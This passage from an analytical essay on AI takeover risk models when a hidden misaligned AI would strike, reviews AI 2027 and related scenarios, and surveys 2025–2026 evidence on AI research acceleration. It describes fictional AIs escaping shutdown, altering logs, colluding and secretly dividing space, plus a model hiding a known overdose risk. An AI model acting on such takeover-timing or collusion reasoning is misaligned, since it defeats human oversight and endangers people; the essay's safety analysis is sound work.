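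Commitment is as hard to date here as in the story of Sable. If governments that understood what was happening could probably still stop fighting each other and shut down the escaped copies, then the first harm comes before commitment and the interval between them is negative.

A change in circumstances can also turn a patient AI into one that strikes early. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 the other way, and OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory through which the copies of Agent-4 coordinate. Agent-4 mostly keeps to its assigned tasks after that. *What if Agent-4 breaks out?*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes an alternative in which Agent-4 learns that OpenBrain plans to shut it down in favour of a safer model, and openly escapes in October 2027. The AI Futures Project, which created *AI 2027*, finds it plausible in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete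 for Control?* that an AI as capable and misaligned as Agent-4 would not "go down without a fight".

### A small model of when to strike

The following model is an illustration and not a forecast. An AI prepares in secret for t months and then tries to take over. The longer it prepares, the better its chance that the attempt succeeds:

P(t) = 1 − e^(−kt)

The constant k measures how quickly preparation helps. With k = 0.1, the chance is about 10% after one month, 70% after a year and 91% after two years. Meanwhile the AI runs a constant risk, at a rate of h per month, that someone catches it or a stronger rival overtakes it. In either case it loses. Its chance of lasting t months is e^(−ht), so its overall chance of winning is

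W(t) = e^(−ht) × (1 − e^(−kt))

Waiting a little longer helps as long as the improvement in P(t) is worth more than the added risk of losing the chance altogether. The two are equal when

k e^(−kt) = h (1 − e^(−kt))

The best moment to strike is therefore

t* = ln(1 + k/h) / k

and an attempt at that moment succeeds with probability k/(k + h). The table uses k = 0.1 throughout. Its last three columns give the ways in which the whole affair can end.

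| h | Best moment | Chance that the attempt succeeds | People or rivals stop the AI first | It attacks and loses | It attacks and wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 17.9 months | 83% | 30% | 12% | 58% |
| 0.1 | 6.9 months | 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 months | 17% | 60% | 33% | 7% |

When an AI is more likely to be detected, it attempts a takeover earlier and its attempts fail more often. Between the first row and the last, the chance of a takeover falls from 58% to 7%, while the chance of a failed attack rises from 12% to 33%. Better monitoring therefore makes people much safer overall, but it could also lead to more violent incidents, so counting only those incidents would give the impression that the danger was growing.

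The success rates also affect the interval between losing control and catastrophe. An AI that waits until it is almost sure to win has usually settled the outcome before anyone sees harm. If an AI strikes with a 17% chance of winning, the outcome is still undecided when the harm becomes visible, and people usually win the fight.

In the model, an AI that is already waiting should strike as soon as its chance of success reaches k/(k + h). Suppose it has prepared for a year with k = 0.1 and h = 0.02. Its chance of success is 70%, below the 83% at which it should strike, so it waits. Then a leaked document leads to an investigation, and h rises to 0.1. The threshold falls to 50%, which the AI passed five months ago, so it attacks at once. Agent-4's open escape follows the same logic, since an AI that expects to be shut down next week gains nothing by waiting.

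If a suspect AI can see an investigation coming, the investigation might provoke the attack it was meant to prevent. The danger grows with the time the AI has already had to prepare. That is a reason to monitor it strictly from the beginning rather than crack down suddenly later, and to be able to cut its power before it learns of the decision.

With k = 0.1, the 30-month wait in *AI 2027* corresponds to a risk of about 0.5% a month and a 95% chance of success. These numbers only restate the story in the model's terms, because nobody can measure k or h for a system that does not exist. But they show how safe Agent-5 must consider itself to wait that long.

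### What the model leaves out

In reality h would change over time. It might rise as the preparations grew and left more traces. In *AI 2027* it falls because Agent-5 gains influence over the people who might stop it, and the falling risk makes further delay more attractive. Preparation would also improve the AI's chances unevenly. An AI that cannot survive without human workers may have almost no chance of lasting success until it has enough robots, and then a good chance within a few months.

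The formula also treats discovery as certain defeat, but a discovered AI might attack at once with whatever chance it had. Discovery would then reduce its chances of winning less, so it would have reason to wait longer. Allowing for such an attack would also give a clearer date for commitment. With k = 0.1, an AI discovered after more than 6.9 months of preparation would win more often than it lost, so people who found it after that would probably be too late.

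Another omission is what the AI might get without a takeover. It could bargain with its developers, argue openly for its aims or keep doing work it values. If cooperation offered it 60% of what it wanted with certainty, an attempt with a 50% chance of getting everything would be a worse choice. MacAskill noted in his criticism of Yudkowsky and Soares that an AI whose goals are only slightly wrong may never want to take the risk. People could discourage takeover attempts by offering misaligned systems something worth keeping, provided the systems believed the offer.

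The AI also has to know k and h, at least roughly. An early system might badly overestimate its chances or never consider the question. It also has to care about what happens after training has changed it. Developers modify their AIs often, and an AI that expected to have different goals in six months would have less reason to wait. Such systems would tend to strike early and clumsily, while others might miss a good opportunity for equally poor reasons. The model describes a consistent planner, so it is probably a better guide to an AI like Agent-5 than to the weaker systems that come before it.

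### Weak systems that cause trouble first

A model of one AI making one attempt also leaves out how that attempt affects everyone else. If a weak system tries and fails, people learn something, and the next system faces a higher h. The *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, an alternative scenario on LessWrong, explores this possibility. In mid-2026 someone publishes a model that can copy itself from one rented computer to another without human control. By November about 100,000 copies are running. Most exist to make money, and about 3% have destructive aims.

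Even that small share would be about 3,000 copies. They attack power grids and water treatment plants with roughly the skill of a human professional, and most of the attacks fail. Governments cannot remove all the copies without closing most data centres, so they pursue the worst offenders and require cloud companies to check their customers' identities. By early 2027 there are about a million copies, many based on a much more capable model that has spread through illegal markets.

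The harm in this story begins long before anyone has lost control for good, so the interval from loss of control to harm is negative. Constant trouble from the rogue copies keeps governments interested in cooperation. Once the much more dangerous Agent-4 appears, governments work together earlier and more sincerely than in *AI 2027*, and the story ends in negotiated coexistence.

Real governments probably would not react this well. *Will there be warning shots?*, from the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that people are not good at responding to shocks. If a disaster caused by a fairly weak AI did lead them to stop the race to superintelligence, that would probably be because many of them were already worried. It concludes that preparation has to begin before the disaster.

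*AI 2027* describes a warning that nearly works. The October leak changes public opinion, brings in the government and leads to a committee vote that would have tied if one member had switched sides. But the committee has no agreed test for whether Agent-4 is safe and no treaty that would let OpenBrain stop without falling behind DeepCent. People could have prepared both before the leak without knowing which system would misbehave. Because the story is fiction, it cannot show how a real committee would vote, but it does show that a warning and the means to act on it are separate requirements.

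### Yampolskiy's case for waiting decades

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, takes the idea of patience much further in an article for the Institute of Art and Ideas. He accepts that a sudden takeover is possible but thinks discussions of AI risk neglect a slower strategy. A hostile AI could spend years or decades making itself essential to energy grids, finance, health care and communications. It could also steer policy through small changes in the advice it gives. People would go along with this because it was convenient and profitable. By the time the AI acted openly, they would have little ability to resist.

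He supports this partly by noting that researchers in biology and economics often treat the ability to wait for a larger reward as a sign of intelligence. But waiting is clever only if the reward is likely to be there later. An animal that may starve tonight should eat now. Similarly, an AI does not age, but its developers can still replace it or change its goals by retraining it.

If an AI runs a 5% risk each year that one of these things will happen, its chance of lasting twenty years is

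0.95^20 ≈ 36%

An AI can therefore wait for decades only if it faces almost none of these risks. It might manage this if it controlled the design of its successors, as Agent-4 does, and had reached an agreement with its rivals. But an AI in such a strong position could probably win much sooner.

The model shows the same difficulty. With k = 0.1, the chance of success after five years is already 99.8%, so another fifteen years could add only about a quarter of a percentage point. Waiting twenty years would be best only if the monthly risk were a few parts in a trillion. If preparation is ten times slower, with k = 0.01, the chance of success after twenty years is 91%, and twenty years is the best time to strike if the risk is about 0.1% a month. Yampolskiy's scenario is therefore most plausible when the AI has to wait for something slow, such as people giving up the skills and institutions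 that let them manage without AI.

That slowness would also give people much of those decades to keep manual controls working, train staff to run a power grid without AI, or divide essential work among systems from different developers. Researchers would have time to improve methods for examining an AI's goals, and one reliable method might be enough to expose the plan. A patient AI would have to anticipate these efforts and slow them without attracting attention.

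An AI that was certain of winning might still wait for decades because it had no reason to hurry. It might find people useful, or at least find that keeping them alive took few resources. People could not infer from this peace that they were safe. In *AI 2027*, Consensus-1 waits to kill people until it wants the land they occupy, so the date depends on how fast its factories spread. An AI that wanted less, or expanded beyond Earth instead, could leave people alone for much longer after they had lost control.

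## How fast AI research is speeding up, as measured in 2025 and 2026

*AI 2027* describes a nine-month takeoff, which assumes that AI will take over AI research and compress years of progress into months. In 2025 and 2026, economists estimated how strong this effect could be, and AI companies began to publish figures on how much of their research AI already does. The best evidence suggests a roughly twofold speed-up at one company, but nobody yet knows whether the speed-up can sustain itself.

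### The feedback loop and r

Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* describes a software feedback loop in which AI improves the algorithms, data and other software behind AI, and the better AI continues the work. A software intelligence explosion occurs if this loop makes progress very fast without extra chips. A company can put a better model to work on research almost at once, whereas new chip factories take years to build.

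The loop speeds up only if improvements do not get harder to find too quickly. Bostrom called this difficulty recalcitrance. Economists measure it with r, the number of times software quality doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

Suppose AI does all the research and the supply of chips stays fixed. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The next doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last one, but twice as many researchers share it, so the time it takes changes by a factor of

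2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

| r | Each doubling takes | Time until progress is ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long as the last | Never, because progress slows down |
| 1 | As long as the last | Never, because the pace stays the same |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long as the last | About 37 months |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long as the last | About 14 months |

The last column starts from a doubling time of 4.5 months. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use this figure for the time better software takes to halve the computing needed to train a model of a given ability. Their 22-person team includes the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

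### Estimates of r

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that feedback could overcome diminishing returns, which means an r above 1. Later that year, Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimated how large the explosion would be. They put r at about 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, and gave a 60% chance that AI would compress more than three years of progress into less than one year, and a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into the same period.

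Davidson and Houlden assumed that research would run about eight times faster as soon as AI took all of it over. Much of their explosion comes from that first jump, which r doesn't measure. An r of 1.2 alone looks too low to produce the explosion, since the table shows that progress would take three years to become ten times faster at that value.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r from historical data for Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. Chan and colleagues report that Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. In two of these areas, the 90% range includes values below 1, so the data do not rule out a loop that fades. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting people who had published papers in each area, which can miss important work done elsewhere.

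The estimates also come from years when companies were buying many more chips. Some of the progress that researchers credit to software may have needed those chips, in which case r would be lower once the supply stopped growing. But most estimates leave out improvements that companies make after a model's main training, so the true r could be higher.

### From r to a date

Chan and colleagues calculate that progress could become ten times faster about a year and a half after AI fully automates the research. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. Their model is

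dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ

A is software quality and E is the amount of research labour. β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find, and λ measures how much adding researchers speeds up research. In this model, r equals λ/β. If AI does all the research, E grows in proportion to A, and each doubling of A multiplies the pace of progress by 2^(λ−β).

Averaging Ho and Whitfill's central estimates gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39 and each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. The simpler formula above assumes that λ is 1, and would give 82% for the same r. The choice of λ makes a considerable difference to the date:

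| λ, with r held at 1.39 | Effect of doubling the workforce | Time until progress is ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | Research goes 2.6 times as fast | 17 months |
| 1 | Research goes twice as fast | 23 months |
| 0.5 | Research goes 1.4 times as fast | 44 months |

The first row is hard to accept for a very large workforce, because duplicated work, which Chan and colleagues list among the obstacles, would push λ below 1. The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, while λ strongly affects how soon. A government would face a different problem if an explosion took nearly four years to reach a tenfold pace rather than 17 months.

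The AI workforce could be large. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that language models read and write) a day, and AI models have used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for this estimate being ten times too high or too low, and they assume that an expert AI would cost no more to run than today's systems.

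### Whether chips set the pace

Twenty million researchers would still have to share the chips they use to test their ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. If experiments limit progress, adding researchers would mostly lengthen the wait for chips.

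In 2025, Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution between researchers and chips, which shows how easily a company can use more researchers to make up for fewer chips. The two can largely replace each other if the elasticity is above 1, and are useful only together if it is near 0.

Their first model used total research computing and gave an elasticity of about 2.6, which would allow an explosion. Their second model accounted for realistic experiments needing more computing as the leading AI models grow, and gave an elasticity close to 0, which would prevent an explosion. They could not tell from the data which model was right, and Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

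How fast AI research speeds up depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. They already predict the performance of large models from much smaller ones, and AI might help them do it better. But some ideas work only at scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, gives large gains with a lot of computing power but fairly small ones with little. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithms improved by a factor of 2.5 a year for the largest models and only 1.5 for small ones. A company with a fixed supply of chips might therefore progress more slowly than the historical record suggests.

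Training time is another limit. A large training run can take three months or more, regardless of the number of researchers. Developers already partly get around this by improving an existing model several times between large runs.

AI may also speed up only some of the necessary work. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing, and AI nearly eliminates the computing needed for one of them. Training becomes nearly twice as efficient, but the other process then limits further gains. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. While it lasted, it could look much like the beginning of an explosion.

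### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, publishes an R&D Automation Index that sorts its research and engineering work into six levels, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the fifth level, AI leads the work and people supervise only in general terms. The share of work at that level or above rose from about 1% early in 2026 to 26% in August. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) add in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that AI at least collaborates closely on more than 90% of the work, and that it wrote more than 90% of the code Anthropic adopted as of November.

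Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Even if they are accurate, the share of work that AI leads is not a measure of speed. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go

1 / (1 − 0.26) = 1.35

times as fast. AI also helps with the other 74%, so the real figure could be higher, but time spent checking its mistakes would lower it. When Anthropic published the index in September, it reported no sustained twofold acceleration.

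By the same arithmetic, the last human tasks have a large effect on speed. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's estimate that Claude spends about 80% of its working sessions waiting for people. Removing the wait entirely would make those sessions five times as fast. A company trying to keep up with its rivals therefore has a growing reason to remove people from the process as automation advances.

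OpenAI's report on research acceleration, also from September, shows rapidly growing use of AI. Willison (2026) describes a chart in it showing that the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on coding agents (AI systems that write and run code on their own) rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. By November, the research organization was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each human workday.

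These figures measure inputs to research, and a company can spend far more on agents without making proportionally more progress. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed still needed human intervention. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 also fails some of OpenAI's debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

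AI does best on problems with a clear score. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare agents to robots that pick the apples on the lower branches. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates what AI can do, ran a test using a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible (The Decoder, *METR introduces a new metric*). People had made the training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and METR estimated that each further 1% took them about 16 hours of work. Six AI models started from an already highly optimized version, had up to $10,000 to spend, and made only small contributions.

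Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison of research decisions with a better result for AI. Claude models from 2025 chose better than human researchers about half the time, and a model from April 2026 did so 64% of the time. Anthropic built the models and made the comparison, but the result is evidence against the view that judgement will remain a purely human task.

### METR's measurement at Anthropic

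The strongest evidence of a speed-up so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. After spending about 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff, METR's researchers estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives the uncertainty range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the pace from March 2024 to October 2025, and says METR thought AI had probably caused most of the acceleration.

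*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, by Chan and Huamani of the Associated Press, reports that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the year to October 2026 as in the previous two years. METR was confident that growth in the computing power used for training did not explain this.

The finding covers only well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, and progress on messier work may not have doubled. Anthropic may also have underestimated its earlier models, which would exaggerate the recent gains.

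Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that publishing the causes of the speedup would help other developers go faster too, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that AI was speeding up the company's research but found it hard to say by how much. He also reported METR's conclusion that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

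Public data suggest less of a speedup. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. The best score rose from 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year, while Epoch put the trend since September 2024 at 14 points a year. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Both findings can be consistent with METR's, because METR followed a single company and saw models that Anthropic had not released. According to Mowshowitz, someone looking only at released models could still argue that the pace had hardly changed, apart from one jump in the spring.

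If that is right, the public learns of an acceleration only after it has begun. Anthropic's documents show that even a company can be uncertain about its own pace. Its safety policy has a threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic declared the threshold met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest released model probably did not meet the threshold.

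### Whether the speed-up sustains itself

A twofold speed-up does not show that an explosion has begun. Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration as progress that keeps getting faster even if companies add no more chips or staff. For this, three quantities multiplied together have to exceed 1:

- the return to research, which plays the same role as r
- the percentage by which research effort grows when AI capability grows by 1%
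- the percentage by which capability grows when algorithms become 1% more efficient

They put the return at 1, because algorithms and research effort both seemed to triple each year. For the third quantity they used 6.5, measuring capability as the exponential of Epoch's index, so each extra point multiplies capability by about 2.72. The second quantity then has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so a model that scores one point higher has to make research about 15% more productive.

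To see how close companies are to the threshold, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Earlier estimates had found close to no productivity gain from AI, but Anthropic's staff said in a survey that it made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below the threshold. The survey answers were probably too high, and if the true gain was twofold, each point was worth about 4%.

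But the threshold is as uncertain as the gain. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year. Using that figure in their formula, with everything else unchanged, roughly doubles the return to research and lowers the threshold to about 7%, which the 9% would exceed. If research effort has been growing fivefold a year instead of threefold, the threshold rises to about 23%. In a note for METR (2026), two of the team call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

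METR's later assessment strengthens the case that AI makes research faster, but it does not show what would happen with a fixed supply of chips. Some of the recent gain may come from moving existing chips to new uses. OpenAI said that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Another hundredfold increase is very unlikely, because it would be impossible if the share were already above 1%.

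### Grading the pace of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* predicted this kind of acceleration in enough detail to check. Early in 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. In the scenario, published in April 2025, AI can replace the best programmer in March 2027, 23 months later. At 65% of the predicted pace, this would take 35 months, until about March 2028.

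AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model*, published in December 2025, had already put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind the scenario did. A major reason was its lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before that point. METR found a doubling while people still directed the work, which bears directly on that estimate.

Later forecasts came closer to the original dates again. In August, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) moved the project's forecasts slightly earlier. The project titled its next update, in November, *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*. Mowshowitz considers a twofold speed-up to be several months ahead of the scenario's schedule.

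That comparison needs care because *AI 2027* gives the speed-up for algorithms alone (1.5 times in early 2026 and 3 times in January 2027), while METR measured overall capability, which also depends on chips. If chips and algorithms each supplied half of the earlier progress, and chips still contribute the same amount, algorithms must now contribute three times as much as before to double the total. This would put Anthropic about three months ahead of *AI 2027*. Across METR's uncertainty range, the figure for algorithms runs from 1.6 to 5 times, so the company could also be a few months behind.

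The forecasts have swung by years in response to about 18 months of data. In August 2025, superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) gave an 8% chance that a closely related measure of progress would triple its growth rate by 2029, and experts gave 20%. METR's estimate suggests that these chances were too low, though it does not show that the scenario's next steps will follow on time.

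### Faster research and the interval

Faster research would shorten the warning window. In the earlier example, developers had six chances to learn from systems that could attempt a takeover but would probably fail. If capability doubled every two months instead of every four, they would have only three. Chan and colleagues also expect that as people do less of the research themselves, they will lose the expertise they need to find faults.

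People might also lose control earlier. Pistillo and colleagues describe a misalignment cycle, in which a misaligned AI influences the training of its successor and sabotages the tests that would reveal the problem. Each generation could then be both more capable and harder to correct. They point out that this can happen without an intelligence explosion if people hand over enough of the work and the checking to AI. At Anthropic, AI monitors flag about 100,000 records of AI activity a week, and people read about 50 of them.

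Faster AI research may not shorten the interval between losing control and visible harm. Suppose an AI would gain control over the design of its successors in 24 months, and would then need 30 months to build enough robots to do without people. If research runs twice as fast, it gains control in 12 months, but mines and factories may still take 30 months to build. People then have a year less to prevent the harm, but the interval is still 30 months. A software explosion by definition needs no new chips, so it could end long before the AI had replaced the workers who keep the existing chips running.

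The interval would shrink if better software also gave the AI quicker ways to act in the world. Chan and colleagues mention factories that build things atom by atom, which might shorten the wait for robots considerably. They add that AI could help design viruses and vaccines equally quickly, but a virus spreads by itself while people have to manufacture and distribute a vaccine. They acknowledge that experiments, supply chains and regulation could slow even a superhuman AI.

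Cunningham and colleagues think AI is more likely to accelerate first in narrow areas such as software and mathematics. An AI might then be able to seriously damage computer systems while still far too limited to run an economy. Harm would appear before people lost control, making the interval between the two negative.

Fast progress also makes waiting riskier for a hostile AI, because its developers might replace it within months or a rival might overtake it. The earlier model of when to strike predicts that the AI would attack sooner and fail more often, unless it already controlled the design of its successors.

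## Rival AIs: a scenario in which no system can win outright

A hostile AI that expects a rival to overtake it has little reason to wait. The AI Futures Project explored this pressure to act early in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a story from early 2026 in which the hostile AI never becomes strong enough to win and has to bargain instead.

The story makes two main changes to *AI 2027*. OpenBrain now has two strong American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each a month behind it, and its misaligned system, Agent-4, fights back when people try to shut it down. It also makes alignment slightly easier, the American government somewhat more competent and AI more persuasive. Easier alignment and a more competent government both help people, so readers cannot conclude that competition alone produced the fairly good ending.

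### From four hospital deaths to a treaty

In spring 2027, competition pushes the companies to sell their best agents early. A hospital network asks NeuroMorph's model to update the software for its medication dispensers. To make the code faster, the model removes a safety check that rarely triggers, and weeks later four intensive-care patients die. Its logs show that it had identified the overdose risk and told nobody. Protests break out, NeuroMorph withdraws the model, and Congress requires AI companies to give their leading models to the Department of Energy for testing.

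NeuroMorph then raises the share of its computing power used for safety from 4% to 9% and improves its probes for detecting signs of deception in a model's internal activity. Elaris has so far kept its models reasoning in readable text, which makes them slower. It now uses NeuroMorph's research to train Elara-3, which reasons in a faster, unreadable form and still does what its developers want.

OpenBrain's researchers begin to suspect Agent-4 in September. Agent-4 expects to lose its position, so it lets Chinese hackers steal its weights. It finds another misaligned AI, Deep-1, at the Chinese company DeepCent, and the two join forces. On 10 October a whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo, as in *AI 2027*, but this time the government can consult a second advanced AI, Elara-3. The President orders Elara-3 and Agent-4 to examine each other. Agent-4 has already altered its logs, and the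 results are ambiguous. Officials still judge Agent-4 more likely than not to be misaligned, and the President orders OpenBrain to shut down every copy of it.

DeepCent freezes its copies of Agent-4 too, but only after Agent-4 has sent its weights to cryptocurrency farms and small data centres around the world. On 5 November Agent-4 publishes its weights across the internet and offers its help to the leaders of several dozen countries, telling them that the United States wants to dominate them. The US government threatens to punish any government that hosts Agent-4, and offers a share of American computing power to those that accept inspections. More than a dozen states, including Russia, India and Brazil, refuse and begin using Agent-4. Soon it is directing drones and missiles for some governments, has hidden access to the military software of others, and is helping terrorists make viruses.

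Even so, Agent-4 and its partner, now called Deep-2, put their chance of taking over at only 10%. Waiting would lower that chance, because Elara-3 has much more computing power and will soon be far ahead. They therefore act early, as the model of when to strike predicts.

On 4 December Iranian drones hit an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates. The United States destroys much of Iran's drone force but goes no further, and the two AIs conclude that they probably cannot provoke the world war they need. They contact Elara-3 and propose a deal.

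The public part is an arms control treaty. Governments shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing at the start of 2028, then reopen data centres as factories produce chips that can run only Consensus-1, a new AI that enforces the treaty. The three AIs secretly design Consensus-1 to divide space as well, with half going to Deep-2, a quarter to Agent-4, and a quarter to Elara-3 on behalf of the United States and its allies. Elara-3 reports all of this to the White House, but the other governments hear only about the treaty.

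### Two losses with different timing

| Date | Conflict on Earth | Division of space |
|---|---|---|
| First credible warning | The hospital deaths of May or June 2027, or the leaked memo in October | None for the public; the White House learns of the offer in December 2027 |
| Commitment | Never reached | During 2028, as Consensus-1 takes over most of the world's AI chips |
| First unmistakable harm | The drone strike of 4 December 2027 | Decades later, when the AIs claim their share |
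| Completed catastrophe | Does not happen | Humans lose three quarters of space for good |

The hospital deaths are the first harm, but they are weak evidence of a coming takeover. NeuroMorph's model had learned to optimize for speed, and its training had not included the conditions that caused the overdoses, so ordinary bad training explains the deaths. The drone strike is stronger evidence, although Iran ordered it and people who didn't know about Agent-4's influence could blame Iran alone.

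If serious harm is counted from the strike, it begins about a year before Consensus-1 is running on most of the chips. The interval is therefore negative, and during that year governments could still have withdrawn from the treaty and resumed fighting. The order is reversed for the division of space. The public sees no loss until decades after the outcome is settled, and by then Consensus-1 is enforcing it.

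Whether the deal counts as a takeover is debatable. Informed officials accepted it, and people on Earth live well afterward. But the officials decided under threat, on behalf of billions of people who knew nothing about it.

It is also a strange bargain, since two AIs with a 10% chance of winning everything come away with 75%. Suppose a war gives people a 90% chance of keeping all of space, and the fighting destroys a fraction c of what that victory would be worth. Let v be the value people place on a quarter of space, compared with all of it. The deal is better for them than war if

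v > 0.9 × (1 − c)

If people value space in proportion to its size, v is 0.25, and the deal makes sense only if the war would destroy at least 72% of the value of winning. If they care mainly about Earth and the next few centuries, v might be 0.95, and they should accept even if the war would do no damage. The AIs value space roughly in proportion to its size and should prefer any share above 10% to fighting, so a tougher negotiator might have offered them 15%. The author acknowledges that the AIs ask for more than their strength justifies, and attributes their success to Elara-3's horror of war and reluctance to risk losing everything.

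Kokotajlo thinks the story moves a bit too fast and ends a bit too well. He takes it seriously because similar turns happen quite often in the team's tabletop exercises, but he suggests that the United States might have kept racing and won, or that a third world war might have started. The author thinks the deal could plausibly fail, and chose the version in which it holds largely because that version was easier to work out.

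### Why rivals might keep people safe

In Bostrom's scenario a single AI has to outwit only people, but an AI with rivals of similar ability also has to outwit systems that can read its code, follow its reasoning and respond at its speed. Such rivals would emerge naturally if, as Hanson expects, progress spreads across many developers. Agent-4 is about as capable in this scenario as in *AI 2027*, where its successor is almost certain to win, but here Elara-3 and the computing power behind it reduce the chance of winning to one in ten.

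A trustworthy AI can also help people find out which other AIs are dangerous. Elara-3 and Agent-4 run hundreds of tests on each other in a week, which would take human researchers months. The honest system has an advantage because it only has to report what happened, while the dishonest one has to keep a false account consistent under close scrutiny. In the story this advantage is just enough, and Agent-4 confuses the experts but doesn't persuade them.

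More developers also means more attempts at building a trustworthy system. Suppose each developer has a 30% chance of success, independently of the others:

| Developers | At least one trustworthy AI | At least one misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 70% |
| 3 | 66% | 97% |
| 5 | 83% | almost 100% |

Having a variety of AIs raises both the chance that at least one is trustworthy and the chance that at least one is misaligned, so variety helps only if one trustworthy AI can contain the misaligned ones. It helps less if developers tend to succeed or fail at alignment together, as they might when they use similar methods or steal each other's models. In the scenario, for example, DeepCent built Deep-1 from a stolen OpenBrain system.

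Finally, companies that compete for customers release powerful systems sooner, which lets the public see what AI can do. In *AI 2027* a committee votes to keep using Agent-4, but in the rivalry story the President shuts it down after months of job losses and the hospital deaths have alarmed voters and officials. One reader objected that people would forget four deaths within days and guessed that it would take about 10,000 to change opinion. The reader may be right about the deaths alone, but unemployment affects far more people and stays in the news longer.

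### Deals, attacks and haste

Rivalry between AIs protects people only while the AIs remain rivals. Agent-4 and Deep-1 each want to use the other and betray it later, so neither can rely on a promise. They solve this by merging their copies into one system in which neither can seize power alone. Later, all three AIs design an enforcer, Consensus-1, that each can trust. People can't trust it in the same way, because they can't check what the AIs have built into it. Some of the leaders who accept it lose power decades later to a world government led by the United States.

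Such deals are risky for the AIs, since any system they approach might report them. If each has a 20% chance of doing so, a plot that needs two other systems has a 64% chance of staying secret, and one that needs five has a 33% chance. But a hostile AI can reduce this risk by choosing whom to approach. Agent-4 first approaches a system that is also misaligned, and contacts the honest one, Elara-3, only when it has an offer that would still work if disclosed. Elara-3 reports the plan at once, and the White House agrees to it.

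Attack may also be easier than defence. Defenders have to protect computer networks, public health and public opinion all at once, while an attacker needs only one of them to fail. If the defence has an independent 90% chance of holding in each area, it has only a 73% chance of holding in all three. The author thinks Agent-4 and Deep-2 would eventually have won by concentrating on the weakest area if Elara-3 had not been about to overtake them.

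A trustworthy AI also obeys the law and asks before taking drastic steps. In the story, Agent-4 secretly helps criminal gangs, then offers to help governments fight crime. Elara-3 would not consider this, or would at least ask permission. A trustworthy AI may therefore need to be more capable than the hostile systems, and Elara-3 is more capable only because the United States has most of the world's computing power.

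Competition also leaves less time for caution. A company whose rivals are a month behind loses its lead if it stops for five weeks to investigate a suspicious result. The rival-AI scenario gives this effect little weight because OpenBrain spends only 3% of its computing power on alignment in *AI 2027*, even without a close domestic rival, so competition could not make it much less careful. That is reasonable for OpenBrain, but it understates the danger of rivalry among companies that start out more careful.

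### Catastrophes that no one intends

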